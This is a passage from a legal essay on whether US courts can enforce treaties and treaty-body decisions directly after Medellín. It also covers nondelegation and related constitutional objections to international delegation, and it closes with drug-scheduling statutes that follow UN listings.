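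Breyer thought it made little sense to separate a treaty's domestic force from that of a judgment interpreting it. His grain example is persuasive for a tribunal that decides what a treaty's existing words mean. It is less persuasive for a council that changes a limit from 100 to 80, because the new number can't be derived from the treaty's text. The D.C. Circuit had made a similar distinction in *NRDC v. EPA*, between interpreting a treaty and filling a gap in it.

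### Does a treaty have to speak clearly?

Lawyers still disagree about how explicit a treaty must be under *Medellín*. McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, reads the case as requiring a clear statement before an international body's decisions get domestic force. He argues that the majority was stricter than earlier cases because Medellín was asking it to give binding effect to the decisions of a foreign institution, and such institutions are harder to control than American agencies. A President can dismiss the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, but his main option against an international body is to leave the treaty altogether. Requiring a clear statement makes senators more likely to notice what power they are giving away.

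This reading explains why Roberts worried so much about losing the option not to comply, but he never gave delegation as his reason. He demanded a clear statement most explicitly when discussing treaties that interfere with state court procedure, so that demand may have had as much to do with protecting the states as with delegation.

Vázquez starts from the Supremacy Clause, which covers "all" treaties and tells judges to follow them. In his view, courts should enforce a treaty as they would a similar statute unless the treaty clearly calls for legislation. His example of one that does is a 1964 agreement with Canada on a shared park, which "requires implementation by legislation in each country". He argues that *Medellín* cannot require a clear statement that a treaty has domestic force, because only one American treaty in effect, a 1929 convention on trademarks, would meet that standard.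 The majority had approved several earlier rulings that enforced treaties with no such wording, and it did not claim to overturn anything.

He therefore prefers a narrower explanation of the result. The majority read Article 94 as leaving governments to decide whether and how to comply with each judgment, and that is not a decision for courts. On this view, a treaty that left no such choice would be enforceable without any special declaration.

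Sloss (2012) argues in *Executing Foster v. Neilson* that courts are mistaken to search for the treaty makers' intention, since they usually had none on this point. In his view, a court should first use international law to determine what the treaty obliges the United States to do, then use American law to determine which officials must do it. If the obligation leaves no discretion, the Supremacy Clause ordinarily binds state officials who can help or hinder compliance. Sloss adds that due process entitles a criminal defendant to a ruling on a treaty defense, provided that he raises it at the first opportunity. Medellín had not done so, so this part of the argument might not have saved him.

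Bradley thinks intention does matter, but courts should look for the intention of the President and the Senate, not of all the countries that signed. This avoids the problem Breyer raised about negotiators coming from different legal systems, because the Senate can state its own view when it approves the treaty. The Senate had long declared that human rights treaties were not self-executing, and courts consistently treated these declarations as decisive. After *Medellín*, it also began declaring that some treaties were self-executing. Vázquez thinks such declarations would have a weaker legal basis if the Constitution's default were against enforcement.

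### What courts have done since

A few weeks after *Medellín*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, described the ruling in *Mora v. New York* (2008) as adopting "a clear-statement rule" for self-execution. Most later authority is less strict.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow but need not. Vazquez (2015) urged the drafters of its new volume on foreign relations to recognize explicitly that "self-execution" covers several different issues. Ramsey (2015) proposed a simpler definition, under which a provision is non-self-executing if it calls for action that American courts are not the right branch to take. Under the final Restatement (Fourth), published in 2018, courts should decide whether the text and context fit an understanding by the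 President and the Senate that courts would enforce the provision directly. Judges should consider whether the provision is precise and obligatory enough for them to apply, and whether it was meant to take effect at once or after further political action. The Restatement adopts no general presumption for or against self-execution. Bradley helped write it, and its focus on American treaty makers matches his argument.

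Appeals courts have paid most attention to whom a treaty provision addresses. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit in which the Marshall Islands sought to make the United States negotiate on nuclear disarmament. Each party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith", and the judges held that this was a commitment for the political branches.

The same court reached the opposite result in *CLMS Management Services v. Amwins Brokerage* (2021), which concerned a 1958 convention on arbitration. Under the convention, the "court of a Contracting State" that receives a dispute covered by an arbitration agreement "shall" send the parties to arbitration. Some American states forbid arbitration clauses in insurance policies, and a federal statute lets state insurance laws prevail over many Acts of Congress but not over treaties. The Ninth Circuit therefore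 had to decide whether the convention applied without an Act of Congress, and held that it did. The First Circuit agreed in 2023, as did the Second Circuit in 2025, abandoning its contrary ruling from thirty years earlier.

These rulings are good evidence against the strictest reading of *Medellín*, because the arbitration convention's order to courts was enough for them to enforce it, even though the convention doesn't declare that it has domestic force. They are weaker evidence about the decisions of treaty bodies, because the duty to send parties to arbitration was in the text that the Senate approved, and no council added it later.

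### Two sample clauses

Suppose a treaty sets up a council that can lower a production limit, and its drafters write:

> Each Party undertakes to comply with the limits that the Council adopts. If a Party fails to comply, any other Party may refer the matter to the Conference of the Parties.

An American court would probably refuse to enforce the council's limits under this clause. The clause uses "undertakes to," wording the Supreme Court found insufficient in *Medellín*, and is addressed only to governments. Its only remedy is diplomatic, which suggests that the parties expected to argue about noncompliance among themselves. Replacing "undertakes to" with "shall" would help a little but leave the other two problems.

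A clause more likely to succeed would read:

> A limit that the Council adopts under this Article has the force of law, from its effective date, in each Party whose constitution allows treaties to have that force. The courts of such a Party shall apply the limit, without further legislation, in civil cases brought by its government.

This wording gives domestic force to the council's later limits as well as to the treaty, so a court could not enforce the original figure and ignore the new one. Like the arbitration convention, it gives judges an order. It also makes a statute unnecessary. Vázquez notes that even the seabed clause Stevens admired does not, since Britain could comply with it by passing an Act of Parliament. The condition about constitutions, which resembles one in the 1929 trademark convention, lets countries like Britain join without changing their systems. The clause names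 the government as the party that can sue because, as Roberts noted, courts usually presume that even a self-executing treaty gives private people no right to sue.

Other parts of the treaty could still defeat it. If another article let each government decide how to respond to a new limit, a judge could conclude that the parties had kept the option of not complying. The Senate could also approve the treaty with a declaration that it is not self-executing. Supporters would want a declaration that it is self-executing, and they might have to accept something like Stevens's waiting period to get two-thirds of the votes. A 120-day wait would give Congress time to block a limit by statute, but it would also delay limits that no one opposed.

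Clear treaty wording settles only what the President and the Senate intended. *Medellín* did not resolve the separate dispute over whether the Constitution lets them give a council this power.

### What no treaty is thought to do alone

The second sample clause covers only civil cases because, on the view the Ninth Circuit took in *Hopson v. Kreps*, treaty rules cannot penalize individuals without a statute. Even Vázquez, who wants courts to enforce most treaties directly, accepts that an ICJ judgment requiring new criminal offenses or public spending would need a statute.

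The main authority on whether a treaty alone can authorize spending is the Constitution, which lets money leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". This wording is not quite conclusive, because the Supremacy Clause makes treaties law too, but the political branches have long treated an Act of Congress as necessary.

The rule about crimes is not based on equally specific text. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812) that federal courts cannot punish conduct until the legislature has made it a crime. That case concerned crimes created by judges, so it supports the rule about treaties only by analogy. A federal trial court addressed treaties directly in *The Over the Top* (1925), a Prohibition-era alcohol smuggling case, writing that they do not "enact the fiscal or criminal law of a nation".

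These limits do not cover everything Congress has power to regulate. Courts have often enforced treaties on trade and property without a statute, although John Yoo, a law professor whose work Bradley discusses, argued that the founders expected a treaty on any subject Congress can regulate to need one. In *Edwards v. Carter* (1978), the D.C. Circuit held that the President and the Senate could hand over the Panama Canal by treaty without the House, even though the Constitution gives Congress power to dispose of federal property.

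Under a well-drafted treaty, the government might be able to get a court order requiring a factory that produces 90 tonnes a day to comply with the council's cap of 80. The government could not prosecute the company for exceeding the cap, or pay inspectors to measure its output, unless Congress had passed the necessary laws. If the company defied the order, however, a judge could punish it for contempt of court, which is already a crime under a federal statute.

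## Constitutional objections to letting international bodies make rules

Even if Congress clearly ordered American companies to obey whatever limit a treaty body sets, a court could strike the statute down if it decided that the Constitution doesn't let Congress delegate this power. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question, so lawyers on both sides argue from cases about delegating power to American agencies and private companies.

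Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, define international delegation as two or more states giving an international body the authority to make decisions or take actions. Scholars disagree about how often the United States delegates significant authority this way. Guzman and Landsidle argue in *The Myth of International Delegation* that significant examples are rare. McGinnis replied that they had overlooked the panels under the North American Free Trade Agreement, which made binding decisions on whether American companies could obtain extra duties on underpriced Canadian and Mexican imports. He agreed that there were few other examples so far but expected more.

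Opponents of such delegations make several constitutional arguments, and a statute that survives one of them may still fail on another.

### Congress may not give away its legislative power

Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from delegating it. A strict reading would rule out most modern regulation, because nearly every agency rule involves choices that Congress left open. Since *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court has therefore asked whether Congress supplied an intelligible principle to guide those choices. If it did, the official who makes them is carrying out the law.

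The Court has struck down only two statutes for failing this test, both in 1935. In one, Congress let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, without saying when he should. In the other, it let him approve codes of fair competition that trade associations drafted for their own industries. The Court has since upheld statutes that told regulators to set "just and reasonable" gas prices or to license broadcasters in the "public interest".

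For a few years after *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court looked likely to adopt a stricter nondelegation doctrine. Three justices in that case supported one, and a fourth, Samuel Alito, offered to reconsider the question if a majority would join him. But the Court declined to adopt a stricter doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts, who had dissented in *Gundy*, voted with the majority.

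The case concerned a charge on American phone bills. Congress requires telecommunications companies to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every three months, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the payment as a percentage of each company's revenue from interstate calls and similar services. The rate was 25.2 percent in early 2022. The challengers called the payment a tax and argued that Congress had to set a rate or a cap.

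Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. Courts and the public must also be able to tell whether the agency has followed the law. Congress has to give more guidance for a rule that affects the whole economy than for a narrow technical one. The statute met this test because it required the payments to be "sufficient" for the subsidy programs, so the FCC could collect no more and no less than the programs needed. Congress had also specified whom the programs should serve and with what kind of service.

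Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He has long wanted to replace the lenient modern test with stricter rules, but he argued that this statute failed even that test. In his view, taxing is such an important power that Congress must at least set a rate or perhaps a cap. He thought even an absurdly high cap would be useful, because members of Congress would have to defend it to their voters.

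If Congress gave effect to limits set by a treaty body, it could satisfy the majority's test by writing a purpose and some boundaries into the statute. But the objection would remain because the decision-maker is foreign. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, explained that Congress may leave choices to an agency because the agency exercises the President's executive power. A council of foreign delegates has no such power. Kavanaugh was also uneasy about American agencies whose heads the President can't freely dismiss, because no elected official answers for their decisions. That concern applies with more force to a treaty body.

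Defenders of international delegation can cite the wording of *J.W. Hampton*, where the Court wrote of guidance for the "person or body" that Congress authorizes to act, a phrase not limited to domestic bodies. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that courts should apply the ordinary intelligible principle test to international delegations, and that many would pass because they are narrower than domestic delegations that courts accept. The note concedes that a delegation might lack an intelligible principle if it gives a treaty body unconstrained power to amend its own treaty.

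Kavanaugh and Gorsuch both wrote that the nondelegation doctrine has less force in foreign affairs. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* suggests that justices who otherwise favor a strict doctrine might uphold broad delegations there. The justices' reason is that the President has constitutional powers of his own in that field. This reasoning would support a statute that lets the President decide whether to adopt a foreign limit, but it gives much less support to one that leaves him no choice, especially if the statute governs what American factories may produce.

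### Dividing a limit and punishing violations

Five weeks later, the D.C. Circuit applied the same test to the AIM Act, the 2020 statute on HFC refrigerants, in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025). Congress had set the national caps but, apart from a small share for essential uses, had not told EPA how to divide the allowances among companies. EPA divided them by past market share, using each company's three best years between 2011 and 2019.

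RMS of Georgia, a small company that trades as Choice Refrigerants, argued that Congress had left EPA free to divide the market however it liked. The judges disagreed because they found guidance for EPA in the Act's background. Congress had modeled the program on the Clean Air Act's ozone title, under which EPA had used market shares, so the judges inferred that Congress expected EPA to use them again.

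RMS of Georgia's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that Congress had given no guidance for about 98 percent of the allowances, not even an instruction to divide them fairly, and that the judges had invented a principle to save the statute. The argument had some force, because the AIM Act expressly borrows several parts of the Clean Air Act but not its method of dividing allowances. The Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 22 June 2026. The denial leaves the ruling in force without endorsing its reasoning.

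If a treaty body set a national cap, an agency would still have to divide it among companies, and *IGas* suggests that Congress needn't give the agency much guidance on how. The ruling doesn't help defend the treaty body's power to set the cap, because Congress set the HFC caps itself.

Criminal penalties make the question harder. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Attorney General's power to ban newly invented drugs temporarily without the usual lengthy procedure. He could do so when a ban was necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", but he had to consider the drug's history of abuse and its risk to public health, and give 30 days' notice. Making or selling the drug then became a crime. The ban lapsed after a year unless he extended it by up to six months.

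In *Touby*, the Supreme Court didn't decide whether Congress must give more guidance when breaking a rule is a crime, because it thought the statute would meet a stricter standard anyway. A treaty body's limit backed by prison terms could force the Court to decide. The government could rely on *Touby* if an American official had to make findings like those the statute required before the limit took effect, but not if the official had to copy the limit.

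### Outsiders may advise, but an official must decide

A related doctrine limits Congress's power to let private parties regulate other people. *The Controlled Substances Act* (2023), a law review essay that challenges a drug statute under this doctrine, reviews the main cases decided before *Consumers' Research*.

| Case | What the outsiders could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) | Some coal producers could set wages and hours for the rest of the industry | Struck down |
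| *Currin v. Wallace* (1939) | Federal tobacco standards took effect in a market only if two-thirds of its growers approved | Upheld |
| *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) | Coal producers proposed prices, which a federal commission could reject or change | Upheld |
| *Association of American Railroads* (2013, 2015) | Amtrak, the passenger railroad, wrote standards jointly with an agency, and an arbitrator could settle disputes between them | Struck down by the D.C. Circuit, then reversed because Amtrak counts as part of the government |
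| *Consumers' Research* (2025) | A private company estimated costs and revenue, and the FCC set the payment | Upheld |

The Supreme Court has let outsiders propose a federal rule or withhold approval of one, but not impose one on their competitors. In *Consumers' Research*, an association of telecommunications companies owned the private company that made the estimates. But the FCC appointed that company's board, approved its budget and could revise its figures, so the majority concluded that the FCC was in control. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed but doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation.

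Treaty bodies don't fit neatly into these cases. *The Controlled Substances Act* treats the UN drug commission and the World Health Organization as "private" because they are outside the American government, which is a strange word for bodies made up of governments. But the Court in *Carter Coal* distrusted the producers who set the rules because their interests were opposed to those of the companies that had to follow them. Governments on a treaty body can have opposing interests too. For example, a country whose factories make the substitute for a chemical gains when everyone has to use less of the original.

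### New law must pass both houses and go to the President

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change a person's legal rights only through the ordinary procedure for passing a statute, in which both houses vote and the measure then goes to the President. An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Rai Chadha to stay in the United States, but the House canceled that decision under a statute that let either house do so by resolution. Opponents of international delegation argue that if an elected chamber can't change someone's legal rights by itself, foreign delegates whom no American elected certainly can't.

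The usual reply is that both houses and the President have already acted. They enacted the statute that requires people to follow the treaty body's limits, and the later limit only determines what the statute requires. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Supreme Court upheld a similar domestic arrangement. A federal statute applied each state's criminal laws, including future ones, on military bases and other federal land in that state. The Court held that Congress had made a continuing decision to keep federal law in line with state law. *Sharpnack* is probably the best authority for a floating reference to a treaty, although opponents can answer that the states are part of the American constitutional system and their voters are American.

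*Chadha* also explains why agencies can make rules without sending them to Congress. In a footnote that Kavanaugh quoted in 2025, the Court listed three safeguards: the statute limits what the agency may do, courts can review whether it stayed within them, and Congress can change or withdraw its authority. These safeguards only partly apply to a treaty body. An American court can't annul the body's decision, though it can review the agency rule that implements it. Congress can repeal the domestic rule but not the international obligation.

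President George W. Bush had this objection to the Clean Diamond Trade Act, which was not to take effect until he certified that the World Trade Organization or the UN Security Council had given its approval. According to *The Controlled Substances Act*, he thought this condition would unconstitutionally delegate legislative power to international bodies, so he treated the certification as discretionary. His position is hard to reconcile with *Currin*. If tobacco growers could decide whether a federal rule took effect, it isn't obvious why the Security Council couldn't. American officials wrote the rule in *Currin*, but they also wrote the diamond statute.

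*Chadha* also restricts how Congress can supervise a treaty body. Congress can't give the Senate or a committee a veto over each new limit. It can delay limits while it considers blocking them by statute, or provide that none takes effect until both houses pass an approving law and the President signs it. Requiring an approving law removes the objection entirely, but it also sacrifices most of the speed that led the drafters to create the body.

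### A changed treaty may need the Senate again

Opponents argue that a treaty body that can change the United States' international obligations is making treaties for the country without the two-thirds Senate vote the Constitution requires. This argument applies even when a decision has no force in domestic law. In a post for Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium*, on a 2013 book by Curtis Bradley, Julian Ku credits Bradley with drawing attention to treaty amendments as an understudied delegation of the treaty-making power itself.

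Defenders answer that the Senate approved the amendment clause along with the rest of the treaty. The Senate appears to accept this argument for minor changes, since its conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention did not cover technical changes to the annexes. This is useful evidence of how the political branches understand the Treaty Clause, but a court could still find a particular change too large to count as part of what the Senate approved.

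Van Alstine (2002), in *The Judicial Power and Treaty Delegation*, defends delegation by treaty more generally. He argues that a treaty American courts enforce directly resembles a statute more than a contract between governments. He reasons that because Congress may delegate limited power by statute, the President and the Senate may do so by treaty, as long as they do it deliberately and within set bounds. He was answering John Yoo, who saw no constitutional basis for letting treaty makers transfer such power to the courts.

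Van Alstine's examples are commercial treaties, including one on the international sale of goods, that authorize courts to fill gaps as cases arise. Those are American courts, whose judges the President appoints and the Senate confirms. His argument shows that treaty makers can delegate, but it does not by itself show that they can delegate to a foreign council.

McGinnis argues that the Constitution, as its framers understood it, allows an international body to change Americans' rights and duties only if a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate gives it that power. He reasons that the difficulty of winning that vote partly makes up for weak control over the body afterward. On this view, the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure has the required approval, but the North American trade panels may be unconstitutional because Congress approved them by ordinary majorities. McGinnis doesn't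 claim to have proved his model correct. The two-thirds requirement would matter a great deal to negotiators, who often prefer an agreement approved by simple majorities in both houses because they can't get 67 votes in the Senate.

### Who may exercise American authority

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the President nominates senior officers of the United States and the Senate confirms them, while Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint junior ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone exercising "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is such an officer. Nobody appoints members of a treaty body this way, and most are foreign officials.

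Yoo published the best-known version of this objection in 1998, in response to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention lets international inspectors enter private American plants to check for banned chemicals, which looks a lot like law enforcement. Opponents of such arrangements can also cite *Printz v. United States* (1997). In that case, the Supreme Court stopped Congress from making local police run background checks on gun buyers, partly because people outside the President's control would have been carrying out federal law.

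Congress dealt with much of the practical problem by requiring a warrant from an American judicial official whenever the owner of a private site refuses an inspection. An American official now decides whether inspectors may enter against the owner's will, but the inspectors still carry out the search, so Daugirdas slightly overstates the result in *Bradley Book Symposium* by writing "Problem solved."

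The Appointments Clause objection is weaker against a council that only sets a limit. Its members get their posts and authority from a treaty, and a properly appointed agency head issues the American rule. They start to resemble American officers only if their decisions bind companies without any domestic step. The Supreme Court hasn't settled how far the clause reaches. In *Consumers' Research*, Gorsuch wrote that one might ask whether even the private company's leaders were officers, but he left the question for another case.

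A less obvious objection concerns the American delegate. If one delegate's vote can commit the country to a new limit, that delegate arguably exercises significant authority and needs a proper appointment. Congress can easily avoid this objection by giving the job to someone the Senate has confirmed.

### Do limits on American agencies apply abroad?

Ku and Bradley think the constitutional principles that limit domestic delegations also limit international ones. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* in one sense starts from the same premise, but it reaches a more permissive result because the domestic test is easy to pass. Ku has argued for stricter requirements, including an unusually clear statement from Congress before a court gives a foreign body's decisions domestic effect. Zaring's *Sovereignty mismatch and the new administrative law* quotes Ku's description of international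 organizations as "largely independent of other mechanisms of federal control".

That independence is a good reason for Congress to be careful, and it may justify requiring Congress to delegate in clear terms, but whether it justifies a ban is less clear. Domestic nondelegation cases depend on how much guidance Congress gave and who made the final decision. The President can't dismiss a treaty body's members, but he sends a delegate to its meetings, can negotiate limits on its powers and can usually withdraw from the treaty. Courts would have to judge in each case whether such controls were adequate, and their record of measuring domestic delegations is not encouraging.

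Daugirdas goes further than the *Harvard* note and argues that the nondelegation doctrine does not bar statutes that carry out international decisions. In 2004, Edward Swaine defended many international delegations, arguing that they spread power among more institutions, as federalism does, though he considered some kinds problematic. His argument is stronger for a body that restrains the federal government than for one that adds to the rules governing private companies.

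Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, discusses a broader criticism, that modern international law takes authority from domestic lawmakers and gives it to foreign states and organizations. One answer is that a state uses its sovereignty when it agrees to such an arrangement, much as a person uses their freedom when they sign a contract. This doesn't settle the US constitutional question, though it may satisfy an international lawyer, because the Constitution divides power among the branches and no branch can change that division by consenting.

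### Would it help to deny decisions direct force?

Bradley and Ku think most of these problems disappear if courts refuse to enforce an international decision until Congress passes a statute. American lawmakers then decide whether it has any domestic effect. Bradley has supported a presumption that decisions of international bodies are not self-executing. Ku and Yoo would extend a similar presumption to most modern treaties, unless the text explicitly provides otherwise. The clear-statement reading of *Medellín* also supports such a presumption.

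Swaine questioned how much this achieves, because an international obligation can influence what the United States does even if no court will enforce it. McGinnis replied that many foreign actions influence the United States without anyone calling them delegations, and that American law has always distinguished between international and domestic duties. McGinnis has the better argument on the nondelegation objection, since a company that no court can punish has not lost any legal right. Swaine's point is stronger on the Treaty Clause objection, because the country has taken on a new obligation whether or not a court will enforce it.

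Daugirdas asks the more practical question of what kind of statute Congress would then pass. Congress could legislate for each decision separately, which avoids the constitutional problem, but it would need to pass a steady stream of laws, and the United States would be in breach whenever it failed to. Congress could instead commit in advance to all the body's decisions. That is far less work, but opponents say such a statute repeats the original delegation. Finally, Congress could authorize the executive branch to adopt new decisions without requiring it to. An American official would then examine each decision, but power would shift from Congress to the President.

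Her point shows that denying a treaty body's decisions direct force in domestic law mostly postpones the constitutional question. If the body meets often, Congress will want to accept its decisions in advance or let an agency decide whether to adopt them, and a court will have to consider whether the Constitution allows that.

### When an agency must copy a foreign limit

Section 606(a)(3) of the Clean Air Act, which requires EPA to match faster schedules under the Montreal Protocol, is an example of an advance commitment. *The Controlled Substances Act* criticizes another, in the statute of the same name. When a UN drug treaty requires controls on a substance, the Drug Enforcement Administration must issue an order controlling it, without the hearings and findings normally needed. The agency can choose only the category of control it considers most appropriate for meeting the treaty obligation.

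Suppose Congress passes a simpler statute, which provides that the agency "shall adopt as its own rule any limit the Council sets". The council lowers a factory's daily cap from 100 tonnes to 80, and the agency publishes a rule setting the cap at 80. The agency would have preferred 90, but environmental groups could have sued to compel it to publish 80, which raises the question of whether the agency had the final say.

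The government would argue that no company had to obey the council until an American official issued a rule. It would add that companies could challenge that rule in an American court by arguing that the council had never validly adopted the limit, or that the agency had applied it to the wrong factories. In *Consumers' Research*, the majority found it enough that the private company's recommendations could not take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". The justices refused to count how often the FCC had changed the figures. The government would say that a court following that decision should ask only whether an official's approval was legally necessary.

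The company's lawyers would answer that approval means little unless the official can withhold it. The FCC could revise the figures in *Consumers' Research*, and the commission in *Adkins* could reject or change the producers' prices. The phrase "regardless of how freely given" applies to an agency that chooses to approve every recommendation, which is different from an agency that a court can order to approve them.

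The company's reading fits the opinion better. A mandatory copying statute probably can't survive on the theory that the agency decides.

The government's better argument is that Congress made the decision. On this view, an agency with no discretion is not usurping legislative power, and its signature is a formality, like the many other duties agencies cannot refuse. The constitutional question is then whether Congress may adopt another body's future decisions as its own, as the Court allowed it to do with state criminal law in *Sharpnack*. The dispute should therefore be about Congress's choice to trust this particular body.

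Dissenting in *Texas v. Rettig*, the federal appeals judge James Ho objected to a health rule that let private actuaries set binding standards. He stressed that the rule handed over substantive lawmaking power, that an agency and not Congress had done so, and that the recipient was a private group with no accountability to the public. The copying statute also hands over substantive power, since it lets others decide how much a factory may produce. But Congress itself has chosen to delegate that power, and the recipients are governments, though most of them answer to other countries' voters or to none. A judge who shares Ho's concerns could reasonably uphold the statute or strike it down.

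In *NRDC v. EPA*, the judges read the statute so as to avoid deciding whether an advance commitment is an unconstitutional delegation. Daugirdas overstates the ruling by reading it as holding that it is. A cautious court is likely to avoid the question again. Kagan's opinion in *Consumers' Research* also read the statute to keep the FCC's power within bounds, and the *Harvard* comment predicts more such readings. A court faced with the copying statute might look for words that let the agency refuse a limit, much as Bush turned a required certification into a discretionary one. If it found them, the agency would have the final say, and other countries could rely less on Congress's promise to follow the council.

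### Features that would help a statute survive

Congress can reduce the risk by setting a range. It could order the agency to adopt the council's cap only if the figure is between 60 and 100 tonnes, and require a new statute for anything outside that range. Members of Congress would then have voted on every cap that could take effect without a new statute, which partly addresses Gorsuch's concern about accountability. The 1998 methyl bromide statute set a limit of this kind on one side by barring EPA from imposing a stricter schedule than the one Congress had seen. The drawback is that the right figure may move outside the range as circumstances change, which is likely for any limit tied to a fast-moving technology.

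Congress could easily state a purpose in the statute. It could write that the agency must follow the council only where a limit protects the public from a named danger, and could list the evidence the council must consider. The *IGas* judges found enough guidance in a related program, but the company's petition shows that this approach is open to challenge when the statute itself gives no guidance. A purpose stated only in the treaty is also less secure because, under *J.W. Hampton*, Congress should supply the principle "by legislative act". Judges can enforce a stated purpose only if they are willing to examine the council's reasons, so Congress should require the agency to publish its own explanation for judges to review.

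The most valuable feature is a power for the agency to reject the council's limit. This makes the limit a recommendation, which brings the statute close to those upheld in *Adkins* and *Consumers' Research*. The power can be narrow. For example, the agency could have 60 days to reject a limit, and only if it found in writing that the limit would not serve the statute's purpose.

Requiring a signature within those 60 days is safer than having the limit take effect automatically if the agency does nothing, and it takes no longer. The FCC has a rule that looks similar to the automatic approach, under which its published figure counts as approved after 14 days. But the majority accepted that rule because the FCC had already reviewed the estimates and set the figure itself, so the deadline only ended its last chance to revise it. A foreign limit that became law through an agency's silence alone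 would be harder to defend.

Declining a limit can put the United States in breach of the treaty. Negotiators can prevent this by giving every party a right to object under the treaty, with a deadline later than the agency's. The agency could then finish its review in time for the State Department to object. But other countries could object too, so the council could no longer be sure that its limits would bind everyone.

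A veto for the United States on the council would also prevent unwanted obligations, because no limit could bind the country unless a delegate who answers to the President allowed it. Voters would then know whom to blame. The federal court in Alaska gave weight to a similar power when it upheld the ship-fuel rules. But a veto protects the President more than it protects Congress, and a later President can't use it to undo a limit that an earlier one accepted. It would also be hard to obtain, because any other country with a large industry at stake would ask for a veto too, and each one would make it easier to block a limit that the rest of the council considers urgent.

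## Other US laws that follow international decisions

Congress has tied other American rules to the decisions of international bodies, in some cases for half a century. These laws differ mainly in who in Washington must act after the body decides. When the parties to a wildlife treaty vote to protect a species, the vote binds American importers after 90 days without an official's signature. When a UN commission lists a narcotic drug, the Attorney General must issue an order. The President may enforce a Security Council embargo but doesn't have to. A World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling doesn't change American law until American officials or Congress decide that it should.

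### Drug control: one commission, two procedures

Two UN treaties require countries to control the drugs listed in the treaties. The Single Convention of 1961 covers cannabis and narcotics such as opium and cocaine. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers LSD, amphetamines and many newer synthetic drugs. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs adds drugs to both treaties' lists after the World Health Organization advises it. The commission has 53 member governments, so most of the countries its decisions bind have no vote.

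The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, with the strictest controls in schedule I. The Attorney General has delegated scheduling to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Before adding a drug, DEA must ordinarily get a scientific evaluation from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), make findings about the drug's potential for abuse, and offer a hearing. It ordinarily can't add a drug that HHS thinks should stay uncontrolled.

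A listing under the 1961 treaty removes these steps. Under section 811(d)(1) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, if treaty obligations require control of a drug, the Attorney General "shall issue an order controlling such drug" and can choose only which schedule to place it in.

The section combines a fixed reference with a floating one. It covers only treaties in effect on 27 October 1970, the day the Controlled Substances Act became law, but DEA applies it to drugs that the commission has listed since. Congress therefore had to legislate again for the 1971 treaty, which it did in 1978, two years before that treaty bound the United States. In a finding at the start of the new law, also in the U.S. Code's *Title 21*, Congress declared the treaty "not self-executing" and stated that the country should carry it out through the ordinary American procedures. The resulting process has four steps:

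1. Before the commission votes, HHS publishes the proposal, takes public comments and sends the State Department a recommendation. The recommendation binds the American delegate.
2. After the UN gives notice of a new listing, HHS decides whether existing American controls already satisfy the treaty.
3. If they don't and HHS agrees with the listing, it recommends an ordinary scheduling proceeding. If it disagrees, it can have the State Department file a "qualified acceptance", which reduces the country's duties to a minimum set by the treaty, and can also seek a review by the UN's Economic and Social Council.
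4. If the ordinary proceeding would miss the treaty's deadline, 180 days after notice, the Attorney General must issue a temporary order. The same duty applies after HHS has objected. The order can only use schedule IV or V, the two mildest, and must leave out any control the treaty doesn't require.

Under the 1978 law, the commission's vote by itself can produce only the minimum that the treaty requires. American officials must justify anything stricter under American standards.

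The binding instruction to the delegate is an unusual safeguard because it gives the public a formal way to influence the decision before anyone is bound, though there may be little time to use it. The Food and Drug Administration, which runs the consultation for HHS, published its notice *International Drug Scheduling; Convention on Psychotropic Substances; Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2026) on 27 February and closed comments six days later, on 5 March. The commission meeting opened on 9 March.

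The instruction also applies only to the 1971 treaty. For the three substances at that meeting that came under the 1961 treaty, FDA invited comments voluntarily and noted that the HHS recommendation would not bind the delegate. Yet a safeguard before the vote would be more useful under the 1961 treaty, because the United States cannot give a listing qualified acceptance and DEA must act on it.

### Two drugs, and two very different delays

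Nitazenes are synthetic opioids that act much like fentanyl. Two of them, N-pyrrolidino metonitazene and N-pyrrolidino protonitazene, appeared on the illegal market in 2023. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), the order that permanently banned both, describes how their international listing took effect in US law.

The World Health Organization recommended control on 21 November 2024, and the commission voted to list both drugs under the 1961 treaty on 12 March 2025. The UN informed the United States by letter on 9 June. On 15 August DEA temporarily placed the drugs in schedule I under its domestic power to deal with an imminent hazard, which the Supreme Court had upheld in *Touby*. It published the permanent order on 12 January 2026, effective 11 February. DEA held no hearing and took no public comments because it reads section 811(d)(1) as excusing it from both.

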